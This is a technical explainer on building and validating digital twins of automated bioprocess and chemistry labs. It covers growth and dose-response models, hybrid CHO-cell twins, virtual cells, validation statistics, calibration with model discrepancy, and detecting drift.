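*E. coli* releases acetate when it takes up glucose faster than it can fully use it. To avoid this, the robot can hold growth at a chosen rate $\mu_{\text{set}}$ below the maximum, which means increasing the feed as fast as the cells multiply:

$$F(t) = \frac{\mu_{\text{set}}\,X_0 V_0}{Y S_f}\, e^{\mu_{\text{set}} t}$$

$X_0$ and $V_0$ are the cell concentration and the volume when feeding starts. For example, a 10 mL culture might have 4 g/L of cells, a yield of 0.5 and a chosen growth rate of 0.4 per hour. With the 400 g/L glucose solution that Hans and colleagues used, the feed would start at 80 microlitres per hour. Their robot fed each reactor in pulses every five minutes, so the first pulse would be just under 7 microlitres. The pulses would reach the maximum of 22 microlitres after about three hours.

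That first pulse raises the glucose concentration by about 0.27 g/L. Cells that can take up 1.5 grams of glucose per gram of cells per hour use it up in less than three minutes, then have none until the next pulse. A twin that treats the feed as a steady flow gets the total amount of glucose right but misses the swings in oxygen and acidity that follow each pulse. Kim and colleagues' model therefore makes the glucose concentration and the volume jump at every pulse. Hans and colleagues wanted these swings because cells in large industrial tanks are also exposed to uneven glucose concentrations.

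### How a small error grows

A culture that starts at 0.1 g/L and grows at 0.6 per hour reaches 2.0 g/L in five hours:

$$X = 0.1 \times e^{0.6 \times 5} \approx 2.0$$

If a twin overestimates the growth rate by 10%, it uses 0.66 per hour and predicts 2.7 g/L, which is 35% too high. For an error $\Delta\mu$ in the growth rate, the relative error in the prediction is

$$e^{\Delta\mu\, t} - 1$$

so it would reach 62% after eight hours. Chemical reactions are often more forgiving, because they slow down as they use up the reactant.

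An unnoticed delay can look like an error in the growth rate. Cells often need time to adapt to fresh medium before they start growing, a period called the lag phase. If this culture has a 30-minute lag that the twin does not include, the prediction at five hours is again 35% too high. A single measurement at that point cannot distinguish the two errors, but later measurements can, because the error from the growth rate keeps increasing while the error from the lag stays at 35%.

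Exponential growth ends when the glucose runs out. With 10 g/L of glucose and a yield of 0.5, both the real culture and the twin stop at 5.1 g/L of biomass, so the twin predicts the final biomass correctly even though its growth rate is wrong. However, it predicts that the glucose will run out after 6.0 hours, when it actually lasts for 6.6. A robot that followed the twin's schedule would start adding glucose while the culture still had about 3 g/L.

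Measurements can stop the error from building up. If the laboratory measures the cells at four hours and restarts the twin from that measurement, its prediction for five hours is only 6% too high, even though the growth rate is still wrong.

### Dose-response curves and assays

Many biology experiments test how cells respond to different doses of a substance, such as an inducer, which switches on the production of a protein. The standard model is the Hill equation:

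$$y = y_0 + (y_{\max} - y_0)\,\frac{d^{\,h}}{EC_{50}^{\,h} + d^{\,h}}$$

Here $d$ is the dose and $y$ is the response, which rises from $y_0$ with no dose to $y_{\max}$ at very high doses. $EC_{50}$ is the dose that gives half the rise, and $h$ sets how steep the curve is. With $h = 1$ and $y_0 = 0$, this is the Monod equation again, with glucose as the dose and the growth rate as the response.

The steepness $h$ determines which doses are worth testing. The response rises from 10% to 90% of its range over an 81-fold range of doses when $h = 1$, but over only a 9-fold range when $h = 2$. If every dose is far below $EC_{50}$ and $h$ is 1, the curve is almost a straight line with slope $(y_{\max} - y_0)/EC_{50}$. The data then determine only this ratio, so a twin fitted to them cannot predict where the response will level off. Dilution errors can distort the curve. If each step diluted by a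 factor of 1.45 instead of the intended 2, as in the dye experiment, the fitted $h$ would be about half its true value.

A twin also has to model the assay that measures the cells' response. Hans and colleagues estimated cell mass from the cloudiness of the liquid. Their robot diluted each sample 20- to 100-fold to keep the plate reader in its linear range, and the software corrected for the depth of the liquid and multiplied by 0.33 to get grams of dry cells per litre. An error in the 0.33 factor would shift every biomass value by the same percentage.

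Some assays need their own statistical model. *Control of parallelized bioreactors II* reports on 192 automated *E. coli* cultures that tested 42 combinations of inducer dose and feed rate to find the conditions that produced the most active enzyme. The model allowed the robot to skip the slow step of separating the cells from the liquid. It estimated the activity under the best conditions as 1,153 units per millilitre, with a 90% credible interval from 992 to 1,321. A twin's prediction could be 10% too high and still fall inside that interval, so this result alone would not be enough to detect the error.

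### Learning the unknown rates

The Monod equation works best when one nutrient limits growth. Mammalian cells are harder to describe because they consume many nutrients at once and may switch between them. Most published work uses Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which drug manufacturers grow to produce antibodies. Twins of these cultures are often hybrid models, in which a learned part supplies the unknown rates.

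Gadiyar, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production*, built one for perfusion culture, in which fresh medium flows in continuously and a membrane keeps the cells in the reactor. For a constant volume $V$, the model moves forward one day at a time:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \Delta t\left(R(s_i) + \frac{u_i}{V}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the concentration of a substance on day $i$, and $u_i$ is the net amount the pumps add per day. $R$, which depends on the state of the culture $s_i$, is the rate at which the cells produce the substance, or consume it if $R$ is negative. Past measurements give every term except $R$, so the software can calculate $R$ for each past day and train a Gaussian process to predict it. The twin combines 20 such models, each trained on a slightly different part of the data, and uses the spread of their predictions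 to measure uncertainty.

Richelle, Andersson and colleagues (2026) combined three models in *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Predictive Digital Twins of CHO Cell Culture*. A neural network predicts growth, and rate equations cover glucose, lactate, ammonium and two amino acids. A simplified map of the cell's metabolism then predicts the antibody and 18 other substances, using the fact that whatever a cell takes up must end up somewhere.

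Software can also search for the missing equation. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) uses a simulated fed-batch reactor whose growth law is hidden from the software. The software tries many formulas and ranks them by how well they explain the data. It can recover the Monod equation from a well-designed experiment, but it failed with data from one with random feeding. A formula is easier to check than a neural network, though several formulas may fit equally well.

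### Three twins compared with real cultures

Hans, Gadiyar, Richelle and their colleagues all compared their models with cultures in automated reactors.

| | Hans and colleagues | Gadiyar and colleagues | Richelle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cells** | Eight strains of *E. coli* | Two CHO cell lines | One CHO cell line |
| **Reactors** | 24 in parallel | 24 in parallel, 250 mL each | 23 past runs, 15 mL each |
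| **Predicted** | Cells, glucose, acetate and oxygen | Live cells, nutrients, waste products and antibody, up to three days ahead | Live cells, antibody and 23 other substances over the whole run |
| **Reported error** | Time when glucose ran out: 6.9 minutes on average, 22.8 at worst | Below 0.5 standard deviations for every variable | R² of the fitted rate equations: 0.91 for glucose, 0.36 for lactate |
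| **Refitted during the run** | Yes, nine times in eight hours | Yes, daily | No |

Hans and colleagues, in the Berlin group of Peter Neubauer and Mariano Nicolas Cruz Bournazou, knew almost nothing about how most of their strains would grow. The robot grew each strain in three reactors and recorded oxygen and acidity continuously. It also took samples to measure cells, glucose and acetate, but the glucose and acetate results arrived up to two hours late. After each set of results, the software refitted the model, adjusting only the parameters that the available data could determine, and recalculated the feed.

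Refitting made little difference to how accurately the model predicted when the glucose would run out. The average error was 7.3 minutes for the starting model and 6.9 minutes after the second refit, with predictions improving for five strains and getting worse for three. For acetate, which the cells also had to use up before feeding could start, the refit improved four of the five predictions that could be checked. The fifth went from 17 minutes too early to 55 minutes too late, which left the average error at about 18 minutes.

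Even the small improvement for glucose may not reflect real forecasting. The refit took place at 1.5 hours according to the paper's text but at 1.88 hours according to its tables, and by 1.88 hours the glucose had run out in the average reactor of every strain. The oxygen level rises sharply when the glucose runs out, so the data used for the refit could already have included the event the software was supposed to predict.

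Gadiyar and colleagues first ran 24 cultures of one cell line and predicted each run with a model trained on the other 23. Always guessing a variable's average would give an error of about one standard deviation, so an error below 0.5 standard deviations is useful. However, a culture in a steady state changes slowly, so a forecast that repeats today's values would be a tougher comparison.

In a second experiment, which lasted 27 days, the software controlled five reactors, and a person approved its changes. In one reactor, its target was to raise the volume of live cells to 30% of the culture. It succeeded, mainly by increasing the flow of fresh medium, which biologists already knew helps cells grow. Three similar reactors without the software stayed below about 20%. Daily measurements let the software correct its mistakes, so it could have reached the target even if its predictions were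 inaccurate.

Richelle and colleagues tested their twin on a harder task: predicting the whole run from only the starting concentrations and the feeding schedule. Its predictions were good for several amino acids and poor for others, such as alanine and glycine. Lactate built up again late in the run, and the rate equations could not reproduce this, which is a clear case of model discrepancy.

Richelle and colleagues also found that a feedback loop in the twin could amplify small errors, especially late in the run. If the twin predicts too many cells, it also predicts that they consume too much, and the network that predicts growth then takes the wrong concentrations as input.

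The tests on new conditions were less strict than they seem. Each test left out one medium or one run, but only from the training data for the networks that help to constrain the metabolic map. The rate equations had been fitted to all 23 runs, and the growth network had been trained on 21 of them. No two runs used the same conditions, so the data cannot show how much of the error came from ordinary variation between cultures.

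### Why a model may fail on the next culture

A cell's maximum growth rate results from thousands of reactions that the cell regulates, and it can change with the strain, the medium or the history of the cells, whereas the rate constant of a simple reaction is the same in every flask at the same temperature.

Even closely related strains can take up glucose at different rates. After the final refit, the maximum rates for Hans and colleagues' strains ranged from 1.39 to 1.60 grams per gram per hour, with uncertainties of 1 to 3%. In a simulation, a feeding schedule designed for one strain overfed another that differed from it by a single deleted gene.

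A new medium can change which nutrient runs out first. If the cells run out of nitrogen while glucose is still plentiful, a Monod model based on glucose predicts that they will keep growing. Refitting its parameters would not fix this, because the equations do not include nitrogen.

Batches can differ even with the same strain and medium. The starting cells may be older or may have gone longer without food, which changes the lag phase. Reactors also differ in how well they supply oxygen, and these differences grow with reactor size. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, describe the move from laboratory cultures of 1 to 250 mL to tanks of 50 to 200,000 litres as the most important challenge for automating this work. They call for shared benchmarks that compare results from the two scales.

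*Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (Hur, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict growth curves outside their training data, using 11 bacterial datasets. Standard growth equations had an average R² of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.16 for averaging the training curves. The equations scored this low even though the researchers had first removed any curve that such equations could not fit.

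Hybrid models did better, and the best one tested on all 11 datasets reached an R² of 0.52. But a neural network without growth equations reached 0.49, so most of the improvement seems to have come from learning how conditions affect growth. The equations were also useful for generating training data. A general-purpose network trained first on simulated curves matched the hybrid model.

### Refitting during a run

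Refitting lets a twin adapt to the particular culture it is modelling. Gadiyar and colleagues' software, which had no data on its second cell line before the experiment, was set to keep at least 98% of the cells alive. After taking control on day 9, it made large changes to the temperature and the flow of medium. Viability began to rise only after day 15, once the model had learned from the effects of those changes. The team's direct comparison of models with and without retraining used simulated cultures, where retraining clearly reduced the error for ammonium, but only after day 6.

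Refitting a model to too little data can make it worse. For one of Hans and colleagues' strains, the starting model, which had no data on that strain, predicted when the glucose would run out to within about 4 minutes, but the first refit got this time badly wrong. The estimated maximum growth rate was 0.36 per hour at the first refit, 0.58 at the second and 0.82 at the third, which was the only refit with glucose measurements available.

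Refitting also makes good predictions weaker evidence that the model is right. If a twin always overestimates the growth rate by 10% but restarts from a fresh measurement every hour, its predictions are never more than about 6% too high, and the wrong rate could go unnoticed for weeks. Parameters can also shift to make up for something the equations leave out. Several of Hans and colleagues' parameters drifted during the run, and the final model described the first two hours less well than earlier versions had. They suggest that changes inside the cells, which the model does not represent, may be one cause.

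A fair test should therefore use only forecasts that the twin made before the relevant data arrived, and should state how far ahead each forecast was made. Running an unchanged copy of the starting model alongside the refitted one also helps. An error of 6% one hour ahead may be good enough for adjusting a feed, but we can infer little from it about whether the twin could judge a protocol before the experiment begins, when there are no measurements to refit to.

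Sometimes a laboratory's goal is to estimate the parameters themselves. In *Cloud-Orchestrated Autonomous Bioreactor Arrays for Closed-Loop Strain Characterization*, Barajas, Edaugal and colleagues (2026) built a set of small reactors that estimates growth parameters as it runs and uses them to choose the next conditions. They used it to find the best growth temperature for *E. coli* in one continuous run of less than 24 hours.

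### Whole-cell models and virtual cells

Growth models don't represent what happens inside the cell. A whole-cell model simulates the cell's known processes, such as copying DNA, making proteins and breaking down nutrients. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first one in 2012, for a bacterium with only 525 genes. Larger cells have far more processes whose rates nobody has measured. The metabolic map in Richelle and colleagues' twin covers just one of these processes, yet it still allows many different patterns of reactions for the same inputs.

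"Virtual cells" avoid this problem by learning from data. They typically predict how the activity of each gene changes when researchers add a compound or switch off a gene. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on measurements from more than 564 million single cells. In 32 tests on held-out data, CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal they considered achievable, compared with 33% for a baseline that uses the average response of the cell population. The best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%, less than the baseline.

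The average is hard to beat because many treatments change the same genes in similar ways. *MRFlow* (2026), which presents another virtual-cell model, includes a simple regression among its comparisons because earlier studies had found such methods highly competitive. Papers cited in *AmbiModBench* (2026) disagree about whether deep learning outperforms simple baselines, and the answer seems to depend partly on the metric.

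Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would increase a particular protein on the surface of thyroid cancer cells. In laboratory tests of its predictions, some compounds absent from the training data increased the protein, though the effects varied between cell lines. The screen is useful for deciding which compounds to test first, but it does not show that CellGemma can predict the size of the effect in a given culture.

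Real measurements still seem to give an advantage. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, runs an annual virtual-cell competition, and Greenwood (2026) covered its latest winners in November in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*. A laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina came first. According to the headline of a DeepTech深科技 article, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

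A twin of a biology laboratory has to predict measurements, such as what the plate reader will show for well C3 after six hours. That depends on how many cells the robot put in the well, how fast they grew, whether they ran short of oxygen and how the reader responds to them. A virtual cell's prediction of which genes become more active doesn't include this information, and the virtual cell does not update itself with data from the laboratory's instruments. It could still supply one part of a twin, such as an initial estimate of how a new cell line will respond to a compound, until the laboratory has its own measurements.

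## Checking predictions against executed experiments

However a twin arrives at its predictions, a laboratory has to run experiments to find out how accurate they are. The comparison can easily flatter the twin, for example if the builder keeps adjusting the model while results come in, or tests it on runs that closely resemble the calibration data. It is safer to work in a fixed order:

1. Measure repeatability by running one experiment several times from start to finish.
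2. Freeze the model, so that nobody can change it once testing begins.
3. Record a prediction and its uncertainty for every planned test.
4. Run test experiments that resemble the ones for which people will use the twin.
5. Compare every result with the twin's prediction and with that of a simple baseline.
6. Accept or reject the twin by the tolerance set beforehand.

Repeatability should be measured first because it limits how small a prediction error anyone can detect. Each repeat has to include the pipetting, the reaction and the assay, since rereading the same plate measures only the reader's scatter. A handful of repeats gives only a rough estimate. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points (a 95% confidence interval, assuming a normal distribution). Twenty runs with the same standard deviation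 narrow this to between 1.5 and 2.9. Three repeats at each of ten conditions are about as informative as twenty runs at one condition, provided the scatter is similar at all ten.

The builder freezes the model by saving its code, parameter values and settings. If the twin refits itself during a run, the builder freezes the refitting rule instead and saves each forecast before the matching measurement arrives.

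The best runs for calibration are not always the best ones for testing. Laky and colleagues' software searches for experiments that reveal the most about the parameters, which may be short runs with poor yields. A chemist will mostly use the aldol twin to find high yields, so the tests should include promising conditions. The runs should be done in random order, because if all the hot ones take place on a Friday, a fault that day will look like an effect of temperature.

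The tolerance should cover every quantity that matters to the decision. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a twin of a heated fluid system with a temperature accuracy target of 1.2 K. In a test that raised the heater power in steps to 9.2 kW, the twin's temperatures were well within the target, but its time constants, which describe how quickly the temperatures respond, were off by up to 8%. The temperature target does not cover that error, and whether it is acceptable depends on how the twin is used.

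### Ten predictions and ten results

Suppose a builder calibrates the aldol twin on twelve recorded runs at 30, 40 and 50 °C, then tests it at ten new conditions. The numbers below are invented. Each measured yield is the average of four repeat runs with a repeatability of 2 points, so its standard uncertainty is 1 point. The error is the predicted yield minus the measured yield. The last column gives the yield of the most similar recorded run, which serves as the baseline.

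| Test | Condition | Predicted yield (%) | Measured yield (%) | Error | Scaled error | Nearest recorded run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 °C, 10 min | 53 ± 1 | 52 | +1 | +0.7 | 59 |
| 2 | 37 °C, 15 min | 68 ± 1 | 69 | −1 | −0.7 | 74 |
| 3 | 37 °C, 20 min | 78 ± 1 | 77 | +1 | +0.7 | 82 |
| 4 | 47 °C, 5 min | 48 ± 1 | 50 | −2 | −1.4 | 54 |
| 5 | 47 °C, 10 min | 73 ± 1 | 72 | +1 | +0.7 | 78 |
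| 6 | 47 °C, 15 min | 86 ± 1 | 85 | +1 | +0.7 | 88 |
| 7 | 47 °C, 20 min | 93 ± 1 | 91 | +2 | +1.4 | 91 |
| 8 | 57 °C, 5 min | 67 ± 2 | 66 | +1 | +0.4 | 54 |
| 9 | 57 °C, 10 min | 89 ± 2 | 84 | +5 | +2.2 | 78 |
| 10 | 57 °C, 15 min | 96 ± 2 | 87 | +9 | +4.0 | 88 |

**Bias** is the average error. With $p_i$ for the predicted yield and $m_i$ for the measured one,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - m_i) = +1.8 \text{ points}$$

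The baseline has a smaller bias, +1.3 points, although most of its predictions are much worse. Its errors largely cancel, because it predicts 12 points too low in test 8 and up to 7 points too high elsewhere.

**Root-mean-square error** (RMSE) prevents this cancellation by squaring the errors before averaging:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - m_i)^2} = 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The baseline's RMSE is 5.8 points, so the model predicts better than the stored data alone. In test 10, however, the twin is off by 9 points, while copying the nearest run gives an error of 1 point.

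**Scaled error** divides each error by the combined uncertainty of the prediction, $u_i$, and of the measurement, $u_m$:

$$z_i = \frac{p_i - m_i}{\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_m^2}}$$

If both uncertainties are realistic, the root-mean-square of these values should be close to 1. Here it is 1.7 over all ten tests but 0.9 over the first eight, so the twin is overconfident mainly in tests 9 and 10. If the twin had given an uncertainty of 3 points for test 9, the same error of 5 points would have been unremarkable. Very large uncertainties would keep the scaled errors low even if the predictions were poor, so the RMSE has to be reported with the scaled errors.

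**Interval coverage** is the share of results that fall inside the predicted intervals. A 95% interval extends 1.96 combined uncertainties on either side of the prediction, which is 2.8 points in tests 1 to 7 and 4.4 points in the rest. Eight of the ten results fall inside their intervals.

**Rank agreement** is the share of pairs that the twin puts in the right order. The twin orders 43 of the 45 pairs correctly, but the baseline orders 40 correctly. Most pairs are easy because the yields range from 50% to 91%. It is more informative to count only the 38 pairs whose measured yields differ by at least 5 points, the smallest difference that matters to the chemist. The twin gets all 38 right and the baseline 34.

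Tests 9 and 10 exceeded this twin's tolerance of 2.5 points on each yield. Even if all ten predictions were perfect, measurement scatter would push at least one over the limit about 12% of the time, so the builder might reasonably have decided in advance to allow one miss. The twin clearly failed because it missed twice, once by 9 points.

The twin could still misrank conditions, even though it passed the ranking check. It overestimates test 10 by 8 points more than test 6, so it could put a condition like test 10 above another that is really several points better. The ten test conditions happened not to include such a pair. Instead of relying on the ranking, the builder could add hotter calibration runs or limit the twin to 50 °C and below, where all seven predictions were within tolerance. Either way, the changed twin needs new tests, because the builder chose the change after seeing these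 results.

### How many successes are enough

Even ten successes out of ten would have been weaker evidence than they seem. If a share $c$ of all predictions would fall within the tolerance, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $c^n$. The lowest value of $c$ that the data still support at 95% confidence satisfies

$$c^n = 0.05$$

For $n = 10$ this gives $c = 0.74$. A twin that is wrong a quarter of the time would pass all ten tests in about one of every 18 sets of ten. To support 95% coverage, a twin must pass 59 out of 59 tests, or 92 out of 93 if it fails one. Eight successes in ten, as in the example, support only 49% coverage.

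For dye mixing, 59 tests are practical, since the robot of Qin and colleagues would need about five hours. For the aldol twin, 59 tests with four repeats each amount to 236 runs, which would take about eleven days at the pace of the Cambridge and Singapore system. Many laboratories will have to settle for a weaker claim, and they should say which claim they have tested.

These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Tests on the same day share the same solutions and the same instrument settings, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction is

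$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of tests per day and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same day. With a correlation of 0.5, sixty tests spread over six days are worth about eleven independent ones.

### What each held-out experiment tests

A held-out experiment tests how well the twin handles whatever was new in that experiment, so the builder has to choose what to hold out.

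| Held out | What success shows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | The twin can predict more runs like those in its data | A new batch, day or recipe |
| Every run of one condition | It can predict a new recipe between known ones | Anything all the recipes shared, such as one bottle of reagent |
| A whole batch or day | It tolerates ordinary changes in solutions, cells and room conditions | A different robot or reader |
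| A whole instrument | It does not depend on the quirks of one machine | Conditions outside the calibrated range |
| Conditions beyond the range | Its equations still hold there, at least as far as the tests went | Conditions further out |

Random splits are the easiest to make and the most flattering. Suppose yields shift between batches with a standard deviation of 4 points and scatter within a batch by 2. A flexible model that has seen other runs from a batch can learn that batch's shift, so a random split gives an error of about 2 points. For a new batch the shift is unknown, and the error is about

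$$\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

Arcadia Science's *Leave-one-batch-out cross-validation reveals strong batch effects...* (2026) measured this effect in real data. The researchers grew nine strains of yeast three times and put each set of cultures on its own plate. They then recorded Raman spectra, patterns of scattered laser light that depend on a sample's chemical composition, and trained a model to identify the strain from the spectrum. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's median score fell from 0.79 when they held out random spectra to 0.32 when they held out a whole plate.

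The model had been relying on differences between plates as well as between yeasts. A second model, trained to identify the plate, had a median score of 1.0. Correcting the spectra statistically for differences between plates removed most of the plate signal, but the score for strains rose only to 0.39. Even that score is optimistic, because the correction used data from all the plates, including the one held out. The data set had only 248 usable spectra, and the strains may have been too similar to tell apart. The two yeast species could be told apart almost perfectly on a new plate, with a score of 0.97, so a strict split does not always produce a low score.

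Guo, Bocklitz and colleagues, in *Common Mistakes in Cross-Validating Classification Models*, examined the same mistake and a second one, reducing the data at the wrong point in the procedure. Any step that learns from the data, such as compressing spectra or correcting for batches, should learn only from the training runs.

In the ten aldol tests, the first seven conditions lie between recorded temperatures and the last three lie beyond them. The large errors appeared in those last three. Wan and Zhu also found larger errors outside the recorded conditions, but the median error was still only 2.47%, compared with 0.74% between recorded conditions.

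Stored runs provide held-out data without further lab work, but they cannot replace new experiments. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test the algorithms that choose experiments and found that most tests use tables of past results. The noise in such a table is fixed, so looking up the same condition twice returns the same number. New runs include both the random scatter and the systematic differences that will be present when a twin is used.

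### When calibration hides an error

A twin can pass its tests and still have the wrong parameters. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed what became the standard way of writing this problem down. In the notation of Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, it reads

$$y(x) = \eta\, f(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

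Here $y(x)$ is the measured result under conditions $x$, and $f(x, \theta)$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$. The factor $\eta$ allows for a scale error, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The term $\delta(x)$ is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best parameters. Its shape is unknown, so the method represents it with a Gaussian process, which assumes only that it varies smoothly. The method estimates $\delta(x)$ and $\theta$ together.

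Ordinary calibration leaves out $\delta$, and the parameters then absorb the error. Suppose a robot delivers 5 microlitres too little catalyst, whatever volume the protocol requests, and that the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of catalyst. The builder calibrates the twin on runs that request 50 microlitres. The reactor really receives 45, so the fitted rate constant comes out 10% too low, and the twin fits the data perfectly. If the yield in those runs is 70%, this is what happens when a chemist changes the volume:

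| Catalyst requested | Catalyst delivered | Twin's yield | Real yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µL | 15 µL | 38% | 33% |
| 50 µL | 45 µL | 70% | 70% |
| 100 µL | 95 µL | 91% | 92% |

The wrong rate constant compensates for the pipetting error only at 50 microlitres. Publishing it as a property of the reaction would also mislead laboratories whose pipettes work properly.

Adding $\delta$ does not automatically solve this. For almost any value of $\theta$, some function $\delta$ makes the sum fit, so the data cannot determine both. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) warns against expecting parameters calibrated this way to have a physical meaning when the model has a discrepancy. It cites work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan in which the estimates were biased and the only remedy was to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

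Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration can give unreasonable parameter values, but that its predictions of the physical response are more reliable than its parameter estimates. Errors in the parameters $\theta$ and the discrepancy term $\delta$ can offset each other within the range of the data, but may stop doing so outside it, where no measurements constrain $\delta$.

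Mirrors for chip-making machines reflect less light after heating. Li and Xiong calibrated five versions of a model on mirrors heated to low and medium temperatures, then predicted the reflectance of mirrors heated to higher temperatures. The Kennedy and O'Hagan method had an RMSE of 0.030, where a reflectance of 1 means that all the light is reflected, and its 90% intervals contained 97.5% of the results. Another method gave much narrower ranges of parameter values, but its RMSE was 0.113 and its intervals contained none of the results, so a narrow range does not show that the parameter values are right.

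Their own method had the smallest RMSE, 0.011. It splits the discrepancy into the part caused by wrong parameters and the part that would remain with the right ones, then assumes an average value for the second part, zero by default. Its 90% intervals contained every result, so they were probably wider than necessary. The researchers compared the methods on one set of mirrors, using data they had altered to protect a company's confidential information, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

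A few well-chosen runs can often help a laboratory more than a better statistical method. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs or working under several operating conditions. In the catalyst example, runs at 20 and 100 microlitres would expose the problem, because no single rate constant fits all three volumes. Repeating runs under the same conditions helps separate noise from discrepancy. MOGP Emulator's *Discussion* gives an example with ten repeat spot welds at each of twelve settings, enough to estimate the measurement error quite precisely. Any remaining difference between the model and the averages must then come from something other than measurement error.

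### Shared errors and missing runs

Comparing predictions with measurements cannot reveal an error that affects both equally. If a chromatograph reads every yield 5% too low, a twin calibrated on its readings will predict yields that are too low, and new readings from the same chromatograph will match them. Similarly, if the twin and the data-analysis software both assume that the robot diluted a sample exactly twentyfold, their results will agree even when it did not.

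The remedy is a measurement that does not share the suspected fault. Delley and colleagues used one in their third case study, where an AI agent had to work out the composition of dye mixtures from overhead camera images. A separate plate reader measured sealed samples of the mixtures, and the agent never saw the resulting scores. In one trial, the agent's error grew from 247 to 307 over four rounds of extra measurements, on a scale where zero is perfect. The agent had added concentrated dye that saturated the camera's red channel, and it had used volumes too small to pipette accurately. However, a second instrument is independent only in the ways it differs from the first, so two plate readers calibrated with the same badly made standard will both give the same wrong result.

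Leaving out runs that went wrong can also make a twin look better than it is. If the builder in the ten-test example dismissed test 10 as an outlier, the RMSE would fall from 3.5 to 2.1 points. If a laboratory reports seven successes and omits three failures, readers will think the data support a success rate of at least 65%, when the full record only supports a rate of at least 39%.

Researchers can legitimately exclude some runs, but they have to set the rule before they see the results, and the rule should depend on evidence other than the result, such as a pressure alarm during pipetting. A surprising yield is not a good reason to exclude a run, and checking only for implausible yields would miss faults like the one in Cambridge, where the false yield of 0% looked possible. If the twin is supposed to predict whether a protocol will finish, the failed runs are the most valuable ones.

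A report should give the number of runs planned, started, finished and compared, and the reason any run is missing. Bai, Zhao and colleagues state that their photochemistry campaign had ten runs and that the comparison included seven full-power measurements, so readers can see that the other three need explaining.

### Drift and revalidation

After a twin is validated, the laboratory keeps changing as pumps wear, lamps fade, and technicians open new bottles of reagent. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls for checking the twin continuously while the laboratory operates and basing safety margins on the twin's documented accuracy.

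A simple way to detect a change in reaction rate is to repeat a standard check reaction at regular intervals. A high-yield reaction may be the one the chemist cares about, but it makes a poor check because its yield barely changes when the rate shifts slightly. Suppose a new batch of sodium hydroxide solution is 10% weaker, which slows the aldol reaction by 10%. A check reaction that normally reaches a yield of 70% would fall to about 66%, which four repeats should reveal. One that normally reaches 95% would fall to about 93%, which could easily be mistaken for random scatter.

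Ordinary runs provide a second check without extra experiments. One possible alarm is two results in a row outside their 95% intervals. If the intervals are right and the errors are independent, this happens by chance about once in 420 runs, or every eight weeks in a laboratory that does 50 runs a week. If the errors shift by twice their usual standard deviation, the alarm takes about six runs on average to go off. A shift half that size takes about 40 runs to trigger it, so a running average of the errors is worth plotting too, because it shows small, persistent shifts sooner.

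Some changes justify new tests before any alarm goes off:

| Change | What may have shifted | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New type or batch of tips | Delivered volume, tip height | Dye transfers at the smallest and largest volumes in use |
| Serviced robot or moved equipment | Positions and clearances | A slow run with empty labware |
| New pump or tubing | Flow rate, travel time | Timed transport of solvent |
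| New bottle of reagent | Concentration, purity | The standard check reaction |
| New lamp, column or detector | Reading for a given concentration | Reference solutions across the range |
| New stock of cells | Lag phase, growth rate | A growth curve in the usual medium |
| Software update | Commands, timing, data processing | A saved protocol and a saved set of raw data |

If the sodium hydroxide is less concentrated than expected, the builder should enter its measured concentration as an input and keep the rate constant unchanged. Refitting the rate constant would make the predictions wrong again as soon as someone opened a bottle of the correct concentration.

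### Finding the source of a mismatch

Suppose the twin predicts a yield of 86% and the laboratory measures 77%. To repair the right part of the twin, the builder needs to know whether the error comes from the deck and its liquid transfers, the process or the instrument. Control runs can help find the source by bypassing these parts one at a time.

- **Instrument:** A technician weighs out a mixture with the composition of an 86% yield and measures it. If the instrument reports 77%, the reaction may be fine.
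- **Deck:** The robot dispenses water in place of each reagent, and the technician weighs the plate after each transfer. One microlitre of water weighs about one milligram, so missing volume shows up directly. Dye can then reveal poor mixing, which weighing would miss.
- **Process:** The technician measures the reagents by hand, runs the reaction at a temperature checked with a second thermometer, and uses the instrument that has just passed its test. If the yield is still 77%, the process model is the likely culprit.

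A control has to closely reproduce the suspected step. In one of Wan and Zhu's tasks, a sugar assay on oysters reads about 30% low. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out the pipettes after checking them with water, but it never tested the assay's 1-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

Another method is to change one thing and check whether the error changes too, as Delley and colleagues' agent did with its pipetting channels. A laboratory can also swap plates between two readers or run the same recipe in a different well.

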